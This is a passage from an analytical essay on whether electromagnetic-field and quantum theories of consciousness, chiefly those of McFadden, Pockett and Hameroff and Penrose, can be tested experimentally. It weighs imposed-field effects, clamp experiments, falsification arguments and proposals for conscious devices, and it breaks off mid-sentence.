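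Ephaptic coupling, the influence of the brain's electric fields on neurons, follows from ordinary physics, so a neuroscientist can reasonably accept it and still reject McFadden's theory. His theory requires the coupling, so the probability of finding it is close to 1 if he is right. Suppose that a neuroscientist who rejects the theory would still have given it a probability of 0.9. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and the discovery hardly changes the odds that McFadden is right. His theory could have failed this test, but passing it doesn't set the theory apart from its rivals. Koch, who helped run two of the experiments, is a prominent supporter of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's causal structure and not to its electromagnetic field.

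In 1993, the philosopher Karl Popper suggested that the brain's electromagnetic waves are the unconscious part of the mind, and that the conscious part interacts with them when a problem needs attention. Lindahl and Århem interpret this as two separate interactions, one between neurons and the field and the other between the field and consciousness. They cite Fröhlich and McCormick's experiment as support for the first. The experiment's result is therefore compatible with the field being either conscious or unconscious.

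## Whether imposed fields change experience

If experience is an electromagnetic field, other electromagnetic fields should disturb it. Yet people live near power lines and lie inside hospital scanners without obvious disruption to their thoughts. McFadden and Pockett have both answered this objection. The strength of their answers depends on how much of an outside field reaches the brain, and in what form.

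### Static magnets and induced electric fields

A static magnetic field passes through the head almost unchanged, but it exerts no force on a charge at rest and only bends the path of a moving one. A changing magnetic field induces an electric field, which can shift the voltage across a neuron's membrane. If a magnetic field B changes uniformly across a head of radius r, the induced field near the edge of the brain is roughly

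E ≈ (r/2) × dB/dt

An MRI scanner's main magnet produces a constant field, often of 3 tesla. Smaller coils switch rapidly to encode position, and they can change the field by about 20 tesla per second at 10 centimeters from the scanner's center. Around a circle with a radius of 8 centimeters, that rate of change induces an electric field of about 0.8 volts per meter.

| Source | Electric field in the brain (V/m) | Time course |
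|---|---|---|
| Power line, 1,000 V/m outside the head | 0.00004 | 60 cycles per second |
| Hair dryer, 0.1 millitesla at the head | About 0.001 | 50 or 60 cycles per second |
| Scanner's main magnet | Almost none if the head is still | Constant |
| Scanner's switched coils | About 1 | Changes lasting less than a millisecond |
| Alternating current through the scalp | A few tenths | Usually 1 to 100 cycles per second, for minutes |
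| Magnetic stimulation | 20 to 150 | Pulses shorter than a millisecond |
| The brain's own activity | 2 to 4 in ferret cortex, up to about 20 in other animals | Mostly below 100 cycles per second |

McFadden cited the figures for power lines and magnetic stimulation in 2002. The figures for the hair dryer and the switched coils are estimates from the formula above.

Power lines and hair dryers produce fields in the brain that are thousands of times weaker than the brain's own fields, so the fact that they don't disturb anyone's experience is not evidence against field theories.

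MRI scanners provide a better test because their main magnetic field is more than a trillion times stronger than the brain's own, as measured just outside the head. If the total magnetic field determined experience, nobody could think normally in a scanner. Pockett says that scanners have no effect on consciousness apart from occasional flashes of light. But people near very strong magnets also often feel dizzy, because the magnetic field pushes on ion currents in the inner ear. This dizziness comes from a sense organ, so it can be explained without assuming that the brain's field is conscious.

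### McFadden's reply

McFadden's first answer is that the head shields the brain from outside electric fields. He compares the conductive fluid around the brain to a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that keeps electric fields out. When an outside field pushes on the charges in a conductor, they move until their own field almost cancels it. For a conducting sphere in a slowly alternating field E₀, the field left inside is

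E_in ≈ 3ε₀(2πf)E₀/σ

where f is the frequency, σ the conductivity and ε₀ a constant. With f at 60 cycles per second, E₀ at 1,000 volts per meter and a typical conductivity for tissue of 0.3 siemens per meter, this gives about 33 millionths of a volt per meter, close to McFadden's figure of 40. By his estimates, a field that weak is about 20,000 times smaller, inside a neuron's membrane, than the membrane's own electrical noise.

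His assumption about shielding follows from the ordinary physics of conductors, and he did not invent it to save his theory. In the terms of Duhem's problem, it is an auxiliary assumption that researchers can check separately by measuring the shielding.

Shielding does not stop magnetic fields, so McFadden needs a different answer for scanners. In 2002 he said that their magnetic fields are static and therefore unlikely to affect the brain. But scanners also have switched coils, which induce electric fields nearly as strong as the brain's own. A better answer is that these induced fields change too fast. A neuron's membrane takes around 10 milliseconds to respond fully to a change in current, so it largely smooths out a field that reverses a thousand times per second. McFadden made a similar point in 2020, suggesting that outside fields don't have the right frequency and strength to couple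 with brain waves.

This follows from his theory, because he defines the conscious part of the field as the part that influences neurons and, through them, behavior. A field that doesn't affect neurons can't change consciousness in that sense. But this definition also means the scanner objection can't distinguish his theory from a purely neural one, because under both theories an imposed field can change experience only if neurons respond to it.

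McFadden also argues that fields from scanners and magnetic stimulation are incoherent from the brain's point of view, so they might disrupt thoughts but could not form them. This is less convincing, because a magnetic pulse over the visual cortex can make a person see a flash of light in a particular part of the visual field. A flash isn't a thought, but it is an experience, and the pulse created it. McFadden would have to say how much structure an imposed field needs before it can create an experience. Otherwise, he could call any successful field structured and any unsuccessful one incoherent.

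*Don't forget the boundary problem!* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) describes an odd consequence of the shielding argument. If shielding keeps one person's field out of another's, then removing the fluid between two adjacent brains, or otherwise connecting their fields, should merge two experiences into one. McFadden could answer, as he does about split-brain patients, that the field needs relays of synchronized neurons to reach that far. But then the boundary of a mind would depend less on shielding than on the connections between neurons.

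### Pockett's reply

Pockett says that everyday fields and scanner fields have no spatial pattern, so the brain's patterns survive on top of them. Whether this is right depends on what she means by a pattern. Let V(z) be the voltage at depth z in the cortex. A uniform outside field E₀ along the same direction changes it to

V(z) − E₀z

In a cortex 2.5 millimeters thick, a field of 0.3 volts per meter adds a difference of 0.75 millivolts between top and bottom, which is often larger than the brain's own voltages outside neurons. If experience depended on the voltage at each depth, a uniform field of this strength should badly distort experience. Researchers produce such fields by passing a steady current through electrodes on the scalp, and people go on seeing and talking normally during the stimulation.

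Pockett can avoid this problem because she describes her layers in terms of charge. Charge density depends on how the slope of the voltage changes with position. A uniform field adds the same slope everywhere, so in uniform tissue it doesn't change the charge pattern. Real tissue isn't uniform, and some charge gathers where gray matter meets the less conductive white matter, but the layers within the cortex should mostly remain, so on this definition her reply follows from her theory.

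It also requires that changes over time don't matter, since she predicts no effect from unpatterned fields whether or not they vary. Her other statements are less clear about this. Jones and Hunt (2023), in *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, quote her original 2000 claim that consciousness is identical with certain "spatiotemporal patterns". Pockett, in *Midwifing a Science of Consciousness*, describes the field theory as being about a four-dimensional pattern, which presumably includes time. If time is part of the pattern, a uniform field that rises and falls could alter it. Pockett's reply therefore works only for the version of her theory in which nothing but the field's spatial shape matters.

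### What stimulation does to perception

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) sends a brief, strong current through a coil held against the scalp. The current's changing magnetic field induces an electric field in the cortex below. McFadden lists the effects of TMS as flashes of light, suppressed vision, interrupted speech, disturbed eye movements and changes in mood and reaction time.

The effect of a pulse depends on when it arrives. Pockett cites experiments in which a pulse to the primary visual cortex 100 milliseconds after a stimulus caused temporary blindsight, where people respond correctly to something they say they didn't see. In the experiment where late pulses to the same area abolished awareness of motion, earlier pulses to it at 40 to 60 milliseconds did too, as did pulses to a motion area farther along at 60 to 80 milliseconds. These times fit a signal that travels from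 the primary visual cortex to the motion area and back.

McFadden thinks the blindsight result supports his theory, because the pulse disturbed conscious processing more than unconscious processing. But some visual signals reach other parts of the brain without passing through the primary visual cortex. These signals could guide a correct response even while the pulse silences that area, so a neural theory also explains the result.

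The imposed field disappears in less than a millisecond, whereas the change it causes in the brain's electrical activity spreads and lasts for many milliseconds. The loss of awareness therefore probably depends on how the neurons respond, rather than directly on the imposed field. A field theorist can accept this, because the neurons' response also changes the brain's own field.

Transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS) is much gentler, passing a weak rhythmic current between electrodes on the scalp. *Fields or firings?* (Hunt and Jones, 2023) reviews its effects on perception. In one experiment, stimulation at 10 cycles per second over the back of the head synchronized the brain's rhythm with the current and affected how well people detected visual targets. In another, people's ability to hear faint sounds depended on whether an oscillating current was near a peak or a trough.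 A third experiment combined tACS at 4 to 7 cycles per second with a flickering image. People matched similar figures better when the current and the flicker were in step, but not when they were out of step.

These effects are modest, and the current also acts outside the cortex. It can stimulate the retina, which makes people see flickering light, and nerves in the scalp, which makes the skin tingle. In 2019, Boateng Asamoah and colleagues showed that stimulating nerves in the skin could account for effects of tACS on the motor system. Experiments on perception therefore need controls that produce the same tingling and flicker with less current in the brain.

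If the effects on perception come from the cortex, they are a problem for Pockett's prediction about unpatterned fields. The field from two large scalp electrodes varies over centimeters, so it is nearly uniform across her millimeter-sized patterns. Her best answer is that the field changed neural activity, which then produced a different pattern. This is reasonable, but it limits her prediction to fields too weak or too fast to affect neurons. McFadden's theory fits these results more easily.

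Restoring consciousness with imposed fields would be more impressive than slightly changing detection. Several groups have tried repeated TMS in patients in a vegetative or minimally conscious state. According to *Possible Mechanisms Underlying the Therapeutic Effects of Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, results were mixed, and treatment guidelines from 2014 found no evidence of a benefit in vegetative states, at least with conventional coils and within current safety limits. This hardly counts against field theories, since nobody knew which field would restore consciousness, and the groups did not try to reproduce a conscious pattern.

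### A field that changes experience also changes firing

Hunt and Jones argue that if the brain's own fields were mere by-products, like the whistle of a steam train, outside fields would probably not affect consciousness. TMS and tACS do affect it, so Hunt and Jones conclude that the brain's own fields must have some causal effect.

A change in experience under an imposed field doesn't show that the brain's own field produces experience, because the imposed field can act directly on neurons. Neuroscientists who think the brain's field is a by-product accept that a field of 100 volts per meter makes neurons fire. In an interview that Hunt and Jones quote, Christof Koch compares brain rhythms with the sounds of the heart, which help doctors diagnose disease but have no known function in the body. Squeezing a heart changes both its beat and its sound, but this doesn't show that the sound pumps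 blood. Similarly, transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) changes both the firing of neurons and the brain's field, so a change in experience could come from either.

McFadden argues that TMS fields are similar in strength to the brain's own, so if TMS affects behavior, the brain's field must too. But most of the TMS fields he cites are stronger than the strongest cortical field he reports in animals, and they are 5 to 75 times stronger than the fields Fröhlich and McCormick measured in living ferrets. The slice experiments are much better evidence that fields of natural strength influence neurons.

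Even weak currents can change when neurons fire, so using them doesn't remove the confound. A tACS field of 0.3 volts per meter shifts the voltage at a neuron's cell body by about 0.03 to 0.09 millivolts. If the neuron's voltage is rising by 0.1 millivolts per millisecond, it will fire 0.3 to 0.9 milliseconds earlier or later. In 2019, Matthew Krause, Christopher Pack and colleagues recorded from single neurons in monkeys during tACS and found that it changed when the neurons fired but not how often. An experimenter who only counted spikes could have wrongly concluded that the current had changed the field without affecting the neurons.

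Some of the studies in *Fields or firings?* try to establish that brain rhythms cause changes in perception. In one, rhythmic TMS pulses over a frontal area that helps control eye movements synchronized the brain's activity more than irregular pulses did, and stronger synchronization went with better detection of visual targets. Comparing rhythmic with irregular pulses controls well for the clicking of the coil and the general effects of stimulation. But neurons followed the rhythm too, so the comparison can't separate their firing from the field. In another study, rhythmic flashes of light also synchronized the visual cortex and improved detection, without any imposed field.

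Hunt and Jones acknowledge that the studies they cite on rhythms and cognition do not typically claim that fields are involved. They connect fields to these findings by arguing that fields help neurons oscillate together. Even if this is right, it supports only the claim that fields influence neurons. To show that experience depends on the field itself, an experiment has to change the field while keeping the neurons' activity the same.

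### Cancelling the field with its inverse

Pockett proposes such an experiment in her sixth prediction. She would impose a field exactly as strong as the natural one but with the opposite arrangement of layers, positive at the surface and negative below, so the two should cancel. If synapses and firing stayed the same, her theory predicts that the experience would disappear, while a neural theory predicts that it would continue.

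She considers this testable in principle but not yet in practice, because nobody knows the pattern that belongs to any particular experience or how to build the hardware to produce its inverse. There is also a more basic obstacle. Within uniform tissue, a field whose sources are all outside satisfies

∇·E = 0

so it adds no charge at any point. It can't cancel layers of charge, whatever its shape. The definition that protects Pockett's patterns from scanners therefore protects them from every other outside field as well. She could define the patterns by voltage instead, but then she would lose her answer to the scanner objection. Fine detail would still not get through. The surface of the brain is around 15 millimeters from a coil on the scalp, and over that distance a pattern that repeats every 3 millimeters shrinks by a factor of about 10¹³.

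The sources of the canceling field would therefore have to be inside the cortex. To cancel a pattern that repeats every millimeter, an experimenter would need at least two electrodes per millimeter in each direction, at several depths. The arrays in Pinotsis and Miller's monkeys were dense enough, but such arrays cover only a few millimeters of cortex, and experimenters mostly use them to record activity, not to stimulate it. Current from so many electrodes would also change the voltage across nearby membranes, so the experimenter would have to show that the neurons still fired at the same times.

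### Clamping the local field potential

Pockett thinks her other proposal, a voltage clamp that cancels the local field potential, is testable now. She suggests starting in the primary sensory area for the experience being tested, ideally with one clamp in layers 2 and 3 and another in layers 5 and 6. According to her hypothesis, even one clamp should disturb the field pattern enough to disrupt the experience. She would begin with animals before trying it on patients.

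The test is informative only if synapses keep working. Pockett argues that they largely would, because most of the channels that transmitters open don't respond to voltage. She is probably right. The voltage driving current through an excitatory synapse is around 60 or 70 millivolts, so removing a field potential of half a millivolt would change the current by less than 1 percent. But the channels that make a neuron fire do respond to voltage, and half a millivolt is enough to change when a neuron close to its threshold fires. Pockett would check the synapses by measuring the current needed for the clamp, but she would also need to record individual neurons.

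A clamp with a single microelectrode would also be far too local. The voltage from a small electrode of radius a falls off with distance r as a/r. If the tip is 5 micrometers across, the size Pockett suggests for recording, the clamp cancels only a tenth of the local voltage 25 micrometers from its center. That distance is about the size of one neuron's cell body, whereas her patterns extend over millimeters. Pockett regards the small range as a possible advantage because it would let researchers find out which parts of the pattern matter. But if a patient noticed no change, Pockett could reasonably say that the clamp had left nearly all of the pattern intact.

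A larger clamp can work in tissue outside the body. Hunt and Jones describe a second experiment from Durand's laboratory in 2019, in which epilepsy-like waves crossed a cut in a slice of hippocampus. When a voltage clamp canceled the field at the cut, the waves no longer activated neurons on the other side. This is a problem for Pockett's experiment, because canceling the field changed which neurons fired.

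A perfect clamp would leave patients' reports unchanged, whether or not it removed their pain. A more realistic experiment would compare two clamps that change local firing by the same amount on average, only one of which destroys the layered pattern. A neural theory predicts the same effect from both, whereas Pockett's theory predicts that only the pattern-destroying clamp would remove the pain. That result would be evidence for her theory but not proof, since the clamps might also have differed in when neurons fired or which types fired. Researchers could attempt a rough version with current electrodes in a small patch of an animal's cortex.

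Pockett acknowledges that even a successful clamp experiment could mean that the field merely accompanies something else, but she thinks the simplest explanation would be that the field is identical to experience. That would be fair if the neurons' activity had stayed the same, but otherwise the simplest explanation would be that the change in their activity altered the experience.

### Field synchrony against firing synchrony

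*Fields or firings?* distinguishes synchronized fields from synchronized firing. This distinction could lead to an experiment that would decide between the two, but the paper doesn't propose one. Hunt and Jones think that synchronized fields, not synchronized firing, bind colors, shapes and other features into one experience. They point out that synchronized firing doesn't always accompany the binding of color and shape, and that it also occurs under anesthesia and in seizures, when people are unconscious.

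Seizures also produce some of the strongest and most synchronized fields in the brain, so if they count against firing as the basis of a unified experience, they count against field synchrony too. Hunt and Jones say that field synchrony is more flexible because bursts of a fast rhythm can occur at particular points in a slow one. But groups of neurons can also fire in this pattern.

Researchers could test this distinction by recording fields and individual neurons together in patients who already have electrodes in their brains for epilepsy treatment. The patients would watch moving shapes that they sometimes see as one object and sometimes as several, and the stimulus would have to stay the same throughout. Trials would be useful when the fields were synchronized but the firing was not, or the reverse. Hunt and Jones's view predicts that the patients' reports would change with the fields,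 while a theory based on synchronized firing predicts that they would change with the firing.

Existing electrodes can be used for this experiment. Their main weakness is that they record only a few of the neurons that produce the field, so firing that looks unsynchronized might be synchronized among the neurons they miss. Local field potentials also reflect synaptic input, which could make them better predictors of experience than spikes even if the field itself had no effect. The experiment could provide evidence against synchronized firing as an explanation of binding, but it could not show that the field was responsible.

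Hunt, Jones and colleagues, including McFadden, introduce a collection of papers on field theories in their 2024 editorial, *Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness*. They write that the idea of fields as the primary seat of consciousness "remains a hypothesis" and that laboratories around the world are testing it, but they don't name an experiment that changes the field while leaving the neurons' activity the same.

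## Whether changing the mechanism changes what can be tested

The central claim of both quantum theorists and field theorists is that experience is process X when condition K holds. For Hameroff and Penrose, X is the collapse of a superposition of tubulins, and K requires the superposition to be large enough, isolated and orchestrated by synaptic input. For Pockett, X is a pattern in the cortex's electromagnetic field, and K requires the pattern to have the arrangement of layers she proposes. By swapping one X for the other, we can separate the difficulties of testing a particular mechanism from those that any theory of this form would face.

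### One sentence, two mechanisms

| Claim | If X is microtubule collapse | If X is a layered field | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Experimenters must detect a shared superposition of billions of tubulins in living neurons. No instrument can do this. | Experimenters must record from all layers of the cortex at once. Existing probes can do this. | Finding X in the brain doesn't connect it with experience. |
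| Influence | They must show that firing depends on how the collapse turns out. | They must cancel the field and see whether neurons fire at different times (McFadden's claim, not Pockett's). | Synaptic input has to stay constant. |
| Dependence | They must destroy the superposition without otherwise changing the neuron. | They must reshape the field without changing the firing. | They have to infer experience from reports or a proxy. |
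| Identity | No further experiment | No further experiment | Anything perfectly correlated with experience predicts the same data. |

The choice of mechanism matters most for presence. In 2017, Pockett compared her predicted layers with recordings that Yoshinao Kajikawa and Charles Schroeder had made in the auditory cortex of awake monkeys. The first wave of signals produced only a very small field around layer 4, as she had predicted. During feedback, however, the negative region reached much deeper than she expected and the positive region was confined to layers 5 and 6, so there was one positive band instead of the two her hypothesis requires. Pockett concluded that her speculation "may be partly right".

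Pockett can still claim that experience is a field pattern, because she can replace the predicted pattern in K with the measured one. Hameroff and Penrose did something similar when they replaced tubulin's changes of shape with dipoles. But one set of existing recordings contradicted the layers Pockett predicted, whereas nobody can make the equivalent recording of a microtubule.

Testing whether consciousness depends on the proposed mechanism could be easier for microtubule collapse than for a field, if anyone ever found the superpositions. A superposition is so fragile that a disturbance far too weak to alter a neuron's chemistry could destroy it. An experimenter who knew where to aim could remove the superposition and leave nearly everything else in place, much as the xenon experiment changed almost nothing but nuclear spin. By contrast, McFadden acknowledged in *The CEMI Field Theory*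 (2006) that experimenters can't switch the influence of the brain's field off and on, because firing neurons always produce a field.

McFadden (2023) later proposed, in *Consciousness*, a way to change the field while keeping firing rates the same. Optogenetics, which makes neurons respond to light, would be used to shift when neurons fire relative to each other. If their fields then cancelled, a person looking at the picture of two faces and a vase should switch from seeing one to seeing the other. Not all neural theories predict the opposite, although McFadden says they do. Neurons respond more strongly to signals that arrive together, so changing the timing also changes which neurons fire next.

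### Identity and the example of heat

Suppose that experimenters overcame all of this and found that experience never occurs without X, nor X without experience. Let T₁ be the theory that experience is X, and T₂ the theory that a law of nature makes X produce experience. For any result E,

P(E | T₁) / P(E | T₂) = 1

so no result favors one theory over the other, whether X is a collapse or a field. Pockett uses this argument against neural theories, yet in the same paper she says that a successful clamp experiment would be "persuasive evidence in support of identity" between experience and field patterns. By her own argument, it would show only that the pattern is necessary.

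The remaining question is why any physical process comes with experience at all, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem. In 1995 he argued that quantum theories face it just as neural ones do. Collapses in microtubules might explain how a brain makes decisions, but one could still ask why anything is felt when they happen, and the same question arises about a layered field.

A common reply is that science accepts that two things are identical when this best explains the evidence. Temperature in a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, and nobody now asks why moving molecules come with temperature. If experience were identical to X, asking why X produces experience would be equally misguided.

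The example deserves a closer look, because physicists had good reasons for accepting this identity. Molecules hitting the walls of a container produce a pressure of

p = N m⟨v²⟩ / (3V)

where N is the number of molecules, m the mass of each, ⟨v²⟩ their average squared speed and V the volume. Measurements on thin gases give pV = NkT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. Combining the two gives

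½ m⟨v²⟩ = (3/2) kT

Physicists can use this to calculate that warming one mole of helium by one degree at constant volume takes about 12.5 joules, which agrees with the measured value. Jean Perrin made a similar case for atoms. He calculated the number of molecules in a mole from several unrelated phenomena, including the jittering of tiny grains in water, and the answers agreed.

An identity between experience and X would be more convincing if it also led to such results. McFadden argues that his does, because it explains why experience is unified and why people can think consciously about only one thing at a time. In *The CEMI Field Theory* he writes that the brain's field is as unified as a single photon. He argues that no time passes for a photon, so all of the field's information is in one dimensionless point. But in relativity a photon has no reference frame of its own, and the brain's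 slow fields stay close to the currents that produce them. The field can change in one part of the cortex while staying almost the same in another.

His explanation of why conscious thought is serial doesn't work either. He says the field can do only one thing at a time because its waves interfere. But electromagnetic fields add, and overlapping signals continue unchanged, which is why many radio stations can broadcast through the same room. Signals could still disrupt each other at the neurons that respond to the combined field, but then the limit would come from the neurons.

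Orch OR is more like the theory of heat in one respect, because its formula τ ≈ ħ/E_G connects the timing of experience with an amount of mass. If the formula correctly predicted the timing of experiences from independently measured masses, that would be a striking success. But Hameroff and Penrose choose the share of tubulins that take part, so the formula does not explain anything yet.

Even such a success would leave a difference between experience and heat. Physicists used molecular motion to explain how hot things behave without explaining how heat feels, whereas a theory of consciousness has to explain the feeling. It still seems reasonable to accept that experience is identical to X, because this is simpler than adding a law of nature that links the two. But that argument would support whichever X had passed the other tests, so it can't help anyone choose between microtubules and fields.

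### When the same report comes from a different system

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, ask under what conditions any theory of consciousness can be falsified. In their model, an experiment produces a set of data, o. The theorist uses data about the inside of the system, such as a brain scan, to predict a set of possible experiences, pred(o). The experimenter uses reports or other behavior to infer an experience, inf(o). The theory fails if

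inf(o) ∉ pred(o)

meaning that the inferred experience isn't among those the theory allows.

Suppose two systems give the same reports but work differently inside. A person looks at a tomato and says "red", and so does a robot with no microtubules. From the reports, the experimenter infers the same experience in both, but Orch OR predicts an experience only in the person. Either the theory or the inference about the robot is wrong. Kleiner and Hoel call swapping one such system for the other a substitution. They prove that if any internal data can occur with any report, there is a substitution for every possible report, so either the theory is already false or every inference from reports is wrong.

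Their proof also assumes that the theory makes at least two incompatible predictions, which Orch OR and the field theories do. More questionably, it assumes that the same report always justifies the same inference, whatever produced it. Suppose an engineer builds a machine to repeat a person's words. If the person says "red", the machine will say "red" with probability 1 whether or not it experiences anything, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the report is no evidence of experience. Kleiner and Hoel reject restricting the inference to humans, because then we could infer nothing about an octopus's experience from its behavior, for example. But we can trust reports and behavior to different degrees, depending on what produced them. An octopus that nurses a wound wasn't designed to imitate a person in pain, so its behavior can be better evidence of experience than the machine's report.

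Kleiner and Hoel suggest that substitutions may also be possible within a human brain. A perfect version of Pockett's clamp would be such a substitution, because it would remove the field but not the report. She couldn't dismiss that report as imitation, because it would come from the same neurons as the patient's other reports. In 2017, Pockett avoided this problem by accepting that conscious patterns must act on the neurons that generate them, since people couldn't otherwise report their experiences. Her position is therefore closer to McFadden's than her denial that consciousness directly causes movement suggests, and it means a perfect clamp should change what patients say.

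Penrose could reply that a perfect robot is impossible because human understanding is non-computable, but a robot with a list of stored answers could still match any finite set of reports.

A theorist could avoid substitutions by defining experience in terms of what people can report. But Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the reports completely determine the data used for the prediction, the theory is either already false or unfalsifiable, because no experiment could produce a new mismatch. McFadden comes close to this problem when he defines consciousness as the part of the field that influences actions and reports. In 2023 he proposed measuring an animal's level of consciousness by how strongly its movements correlate with its brain's field. Used alone, this method would make any field that correlated strongly with movement conscious by definition. His theory remains falsifiable if experimenters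 first measure the field's effect on neurons and then check whether people report the information the field carried.

A similar dispute exists over theories that define experience by function. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, proves that no substitutions exist for a broad class of these theories. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) replies by replacing a system with the shortest program that computes the same function. If the theory's prediction changes, there is a mismatch. If it never changes, the theory is trivial because the system's inner workings don't matter. Ganesh's proof doesn't help Orch OR or the field theories because, under both, function is not enough for experience.

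### The unfolding argument and the hard criteria

The best-known substitution targets theories that tie experience to feedback loops. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, point out that a network without loops can do the same job as one with them. Suppose that a looped network updates its state h with each input x by a rule f. After two inputs, its state is

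h₂ = f(f(h₀, x₁), x₂)

A network without loops can produce the same result by using two copies of f, one after the other, which is called unfolding. Unfolding an hour of activity in one-millisecond steps would take 3.6 million copies of the network, so unfolding a brain is impractical. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* therefore describes the threat as logical rather than empirical. Even so, it raises the question of how anyone could test the claim that only the looped network is conscious, because no report could reveal the difference.

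McFadden claims that field theories are "impervious" to this argument, since networks with and without loops could produce the same field. They could, but an engineer could also build the copy from chips shielded so that their fields don't affect each other. That copy would give the same reports with a different field, so his theory has the same problem in another form. A copy without microtubules would also give the same reports, so quantum theories that depend on microtubules have this problem too.

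Unfolding is one of four criteria that Doerig and colleagues propose for theories of consciousness. A theory should also explain why the same stimulus is sometimes conscious and sometimes not, avoid attributing consciousness to tiny networks without good reason, and identify which systems other than humans are conscious. They judge that Orch OR fails to explain the difference between conscious and unconscious cases, because it connects consciousness with understanding and then understanding with quantum physics. This is a little harsh, since they count anesthesia as an unconscious state that theories should explain, and Hameroff makes a definite claim about what anesthetics do to microtubules. But Orch OR explains much less about why a person sees a faint image on one trial and misses it on the next.

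The review didn't include any field theories, so McFadden assessed them himself, using these criteria and seven others, and concluded that they outperform all conventional theories. One of his main arguments is that EEG signals correlate well with consciousness. He argues that many firing patterns can produce the same EEG, so if consciousness depended on firing, any unconscious patterns that produced the same signal as conscious ones would weaken the correlation. But different fields inside the brain can also produce the same EEG at the scalp, so the same reasoning would lower the expected correlation for field theories just as much.

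McFadden's answer about small networks has a similar weakness. He says they are unconscious because a field needs 2 to 4 volts per meter to influence firing, which takes thousands or millions of neurons. But Fröhlich and McCormick found effects at 0.5 volts per meter in brain slices, and by McFadden's earlier estimate, a single neuron's field can affect about 200 of its neighbors. Two adjacent neurons that control a muscle would then have a field that influences behavior. McFadden could say their field carries too little information for a thought, but he doesn't say how much is enough. Similarly, Hameroff and Penrose don't say how organized a collapse must be in Orch OR.

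According to *Comparing theories of consciousness*, several commentators objected that the criteria favor functionalism, the view that what matters for consciousness is what a system does. *When philosophical nuance matters* criticizes the unfolding argument for restricting which theories count as scientific before anyone tests them. These are good objections when someone uses the argument to reject a theory outright. A theorist who says that microtubules or fields are essential is denying functionalism, so an argument that assumes functionalism can't refute the theory. But an experimenter still has to say how to find out whether the unfolded copy is conscious.

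### Building a conscious device

Building the proposed mechanism outside the brain could avoid the difficulty of altering a living one. Pockett predicts that the right electromagnetic field would be conscious even if hardware produced it. She suggests copying the anatomy of the cortex in silicon, or crossing several beams of radiation to form a pattern where they meet.

The beams would probably produce the wrong kind of pattern. Two beams that meet head-on form stripes half a wavelength apart, so stripes 1 millimeter apart require a wavelength of 2 millimeters and a frequency of

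f = c/λ ≈ (3 × 10⁸ m/s) / (0.002 m) = 1.5 × 10¹¹ cycles per second

That is over a billion times faster than most of the brain's electrical activity, and the field at each point would average to zero. The beams would also contain no charge, so they couldn't reproduce Pockett's layers if those are layers of charge. A silicon cortex might reproduce them, but a field in a device has no way of reporting an experience, and programming a loudspeaker to say "I see red" would not show that the field had one.

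McFadden's theory seems better suited to this test, because a conscious field should affect what the device does. His 2025 paper *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* proposes a computer with ordinary logic circuits, a layer in which their fields interfere, and sensors that let the combined field alter the circuits. As a possible precedent, he cites a chip that researchers at the University of Sussex "evolved" in the 1990s to tell two tones apart. They repeatedly kept the best-performing versions of its circuit and varied them. After 5,000 generations, some components had no wired connection to the input or output, yet the chip worked less well without them. McFadden thinks they probably acted through electromagnetic fields.

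If he is right, the Sussex chip already had a field that influenced its output, but few people would conclude that it experienced the tones. McFadden would presumably say that its field wasn't complex enough. We would have to make the same judgment about a more advanced chip, and intelligent behavior wouldn't settle it, since ordinary computers can behave intelligently too. Colin Hales, another field theorist, wants to build chips that physically reproduce the brain's fields and compare them with computers that only simulate those fields. If the physical version performed better, that would be good evidence that fields are useful for computing, but it wouldn't show whether the chip had experiences.

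McFadden calls a synthetic consciousness "the only definitive proof" of a theory. At the end of the same paper, he asks how anyone would verify that a machine was conscious, and suggests that perhaps only a conscious AI could answer. The proof therefore depends on a test that nobody has. He also says that a "demonstrably conscious" conventional computer would falsify his theory, but without such a test, a defender could always deny that the computer had been shown to be conscious.

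### Linking a brain to a quantum computer

A person attached to a device could at least report what they experience. In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, Hartmut Neven of Google Quantum AI and colleagues propose entangling quantum states in a human brain with a quantum computer. They predict that the person would have richer experiences, which would take more bits of information to describe.

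Neven and colleagues propose that experience occurs when a superposition forms, not when it collapses, as Penrose says. One reason is that if collapse caused experiences in a whole set of entangled particles at once, measuring one particle could send a signal to the others faster than light. The change makes little difference to the experiment. Neven and colleagues say that their tests could also examine Penrose's idea, since the collapse of a larger superposition should produce a richer experience too. They therefore couldn't tell from a positive result which version was right.

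A more serious problem is that reports can't reveal entanglement by themselves. Suppose that one qubit in the brain and one in the computer share the state

(|00⟩ + |11⟩) / √2

and the link between them is then closed. Whatever the person says afterwards depends only on the brain's half of this state. Any measurement of that half gives one of two results with equal probability, exactly as if someone had tossed a coin and set the qubit accordingly. A person whose brain received random bits from an ordinary computer would be just as likely to report a richer experience.

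If the link stays open, the quantum computer can change what the person says, but it also changes the signals in the person's brain. People might describe more experiences for the same reason they would with a new sense organ. Pockett's clamp has the same weakness. Neven and colleagues could try the link on themselves, but they would still have to remember the experience and describe it to others.

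Their preparatory experiment does not use reports. They would connect two qubits to a piece of biological material, such as a microtubule or a neuron, without connecting the qubits directly. If the qubits became entangled, the material must have quantum properties. The result would be clear, but it would only show that quantum properties are present, and that is a weak finding because an optical fiber can also transmit entanglement. The group also plans to repeat the xenon experiment with fruit flies and with brain organoids, which are small clusters of human neurons grown in a dish. Organoids allow precise recordings, but there is even less agreement about whether they have experiences than about whether mice do.

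### Theories that are both quantum and electromagnetic

Some theories combine quantum and electromagnetic mechanisms. Quantum brain dynamics began with a 1967 proposal by Luigi Ricciardi and Hiroomi Umezawa that memories are ordered quantum states extending over many parts of the brain. Later versions place this order in the electric dipoles of water molecules and the electromagnetic field around them. Joachim Keppler proposes that the source of experience is the zero-point field, the electromagnetic fluctuations that quantum theory predicts even in empty space. In his theory, glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, couples to this field in columns of the cortex.

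These theories can't use the fact that hospitals record the brain's field every day, because those recordings fit classical physics. To test them, researchers would have to find the ordered quantum states, so the presence claim is as hard to establish as it is for Orch OR. Heat is also a problem for Keppler's theory. The average energy of a field oscillation of frequency f at temperature T is

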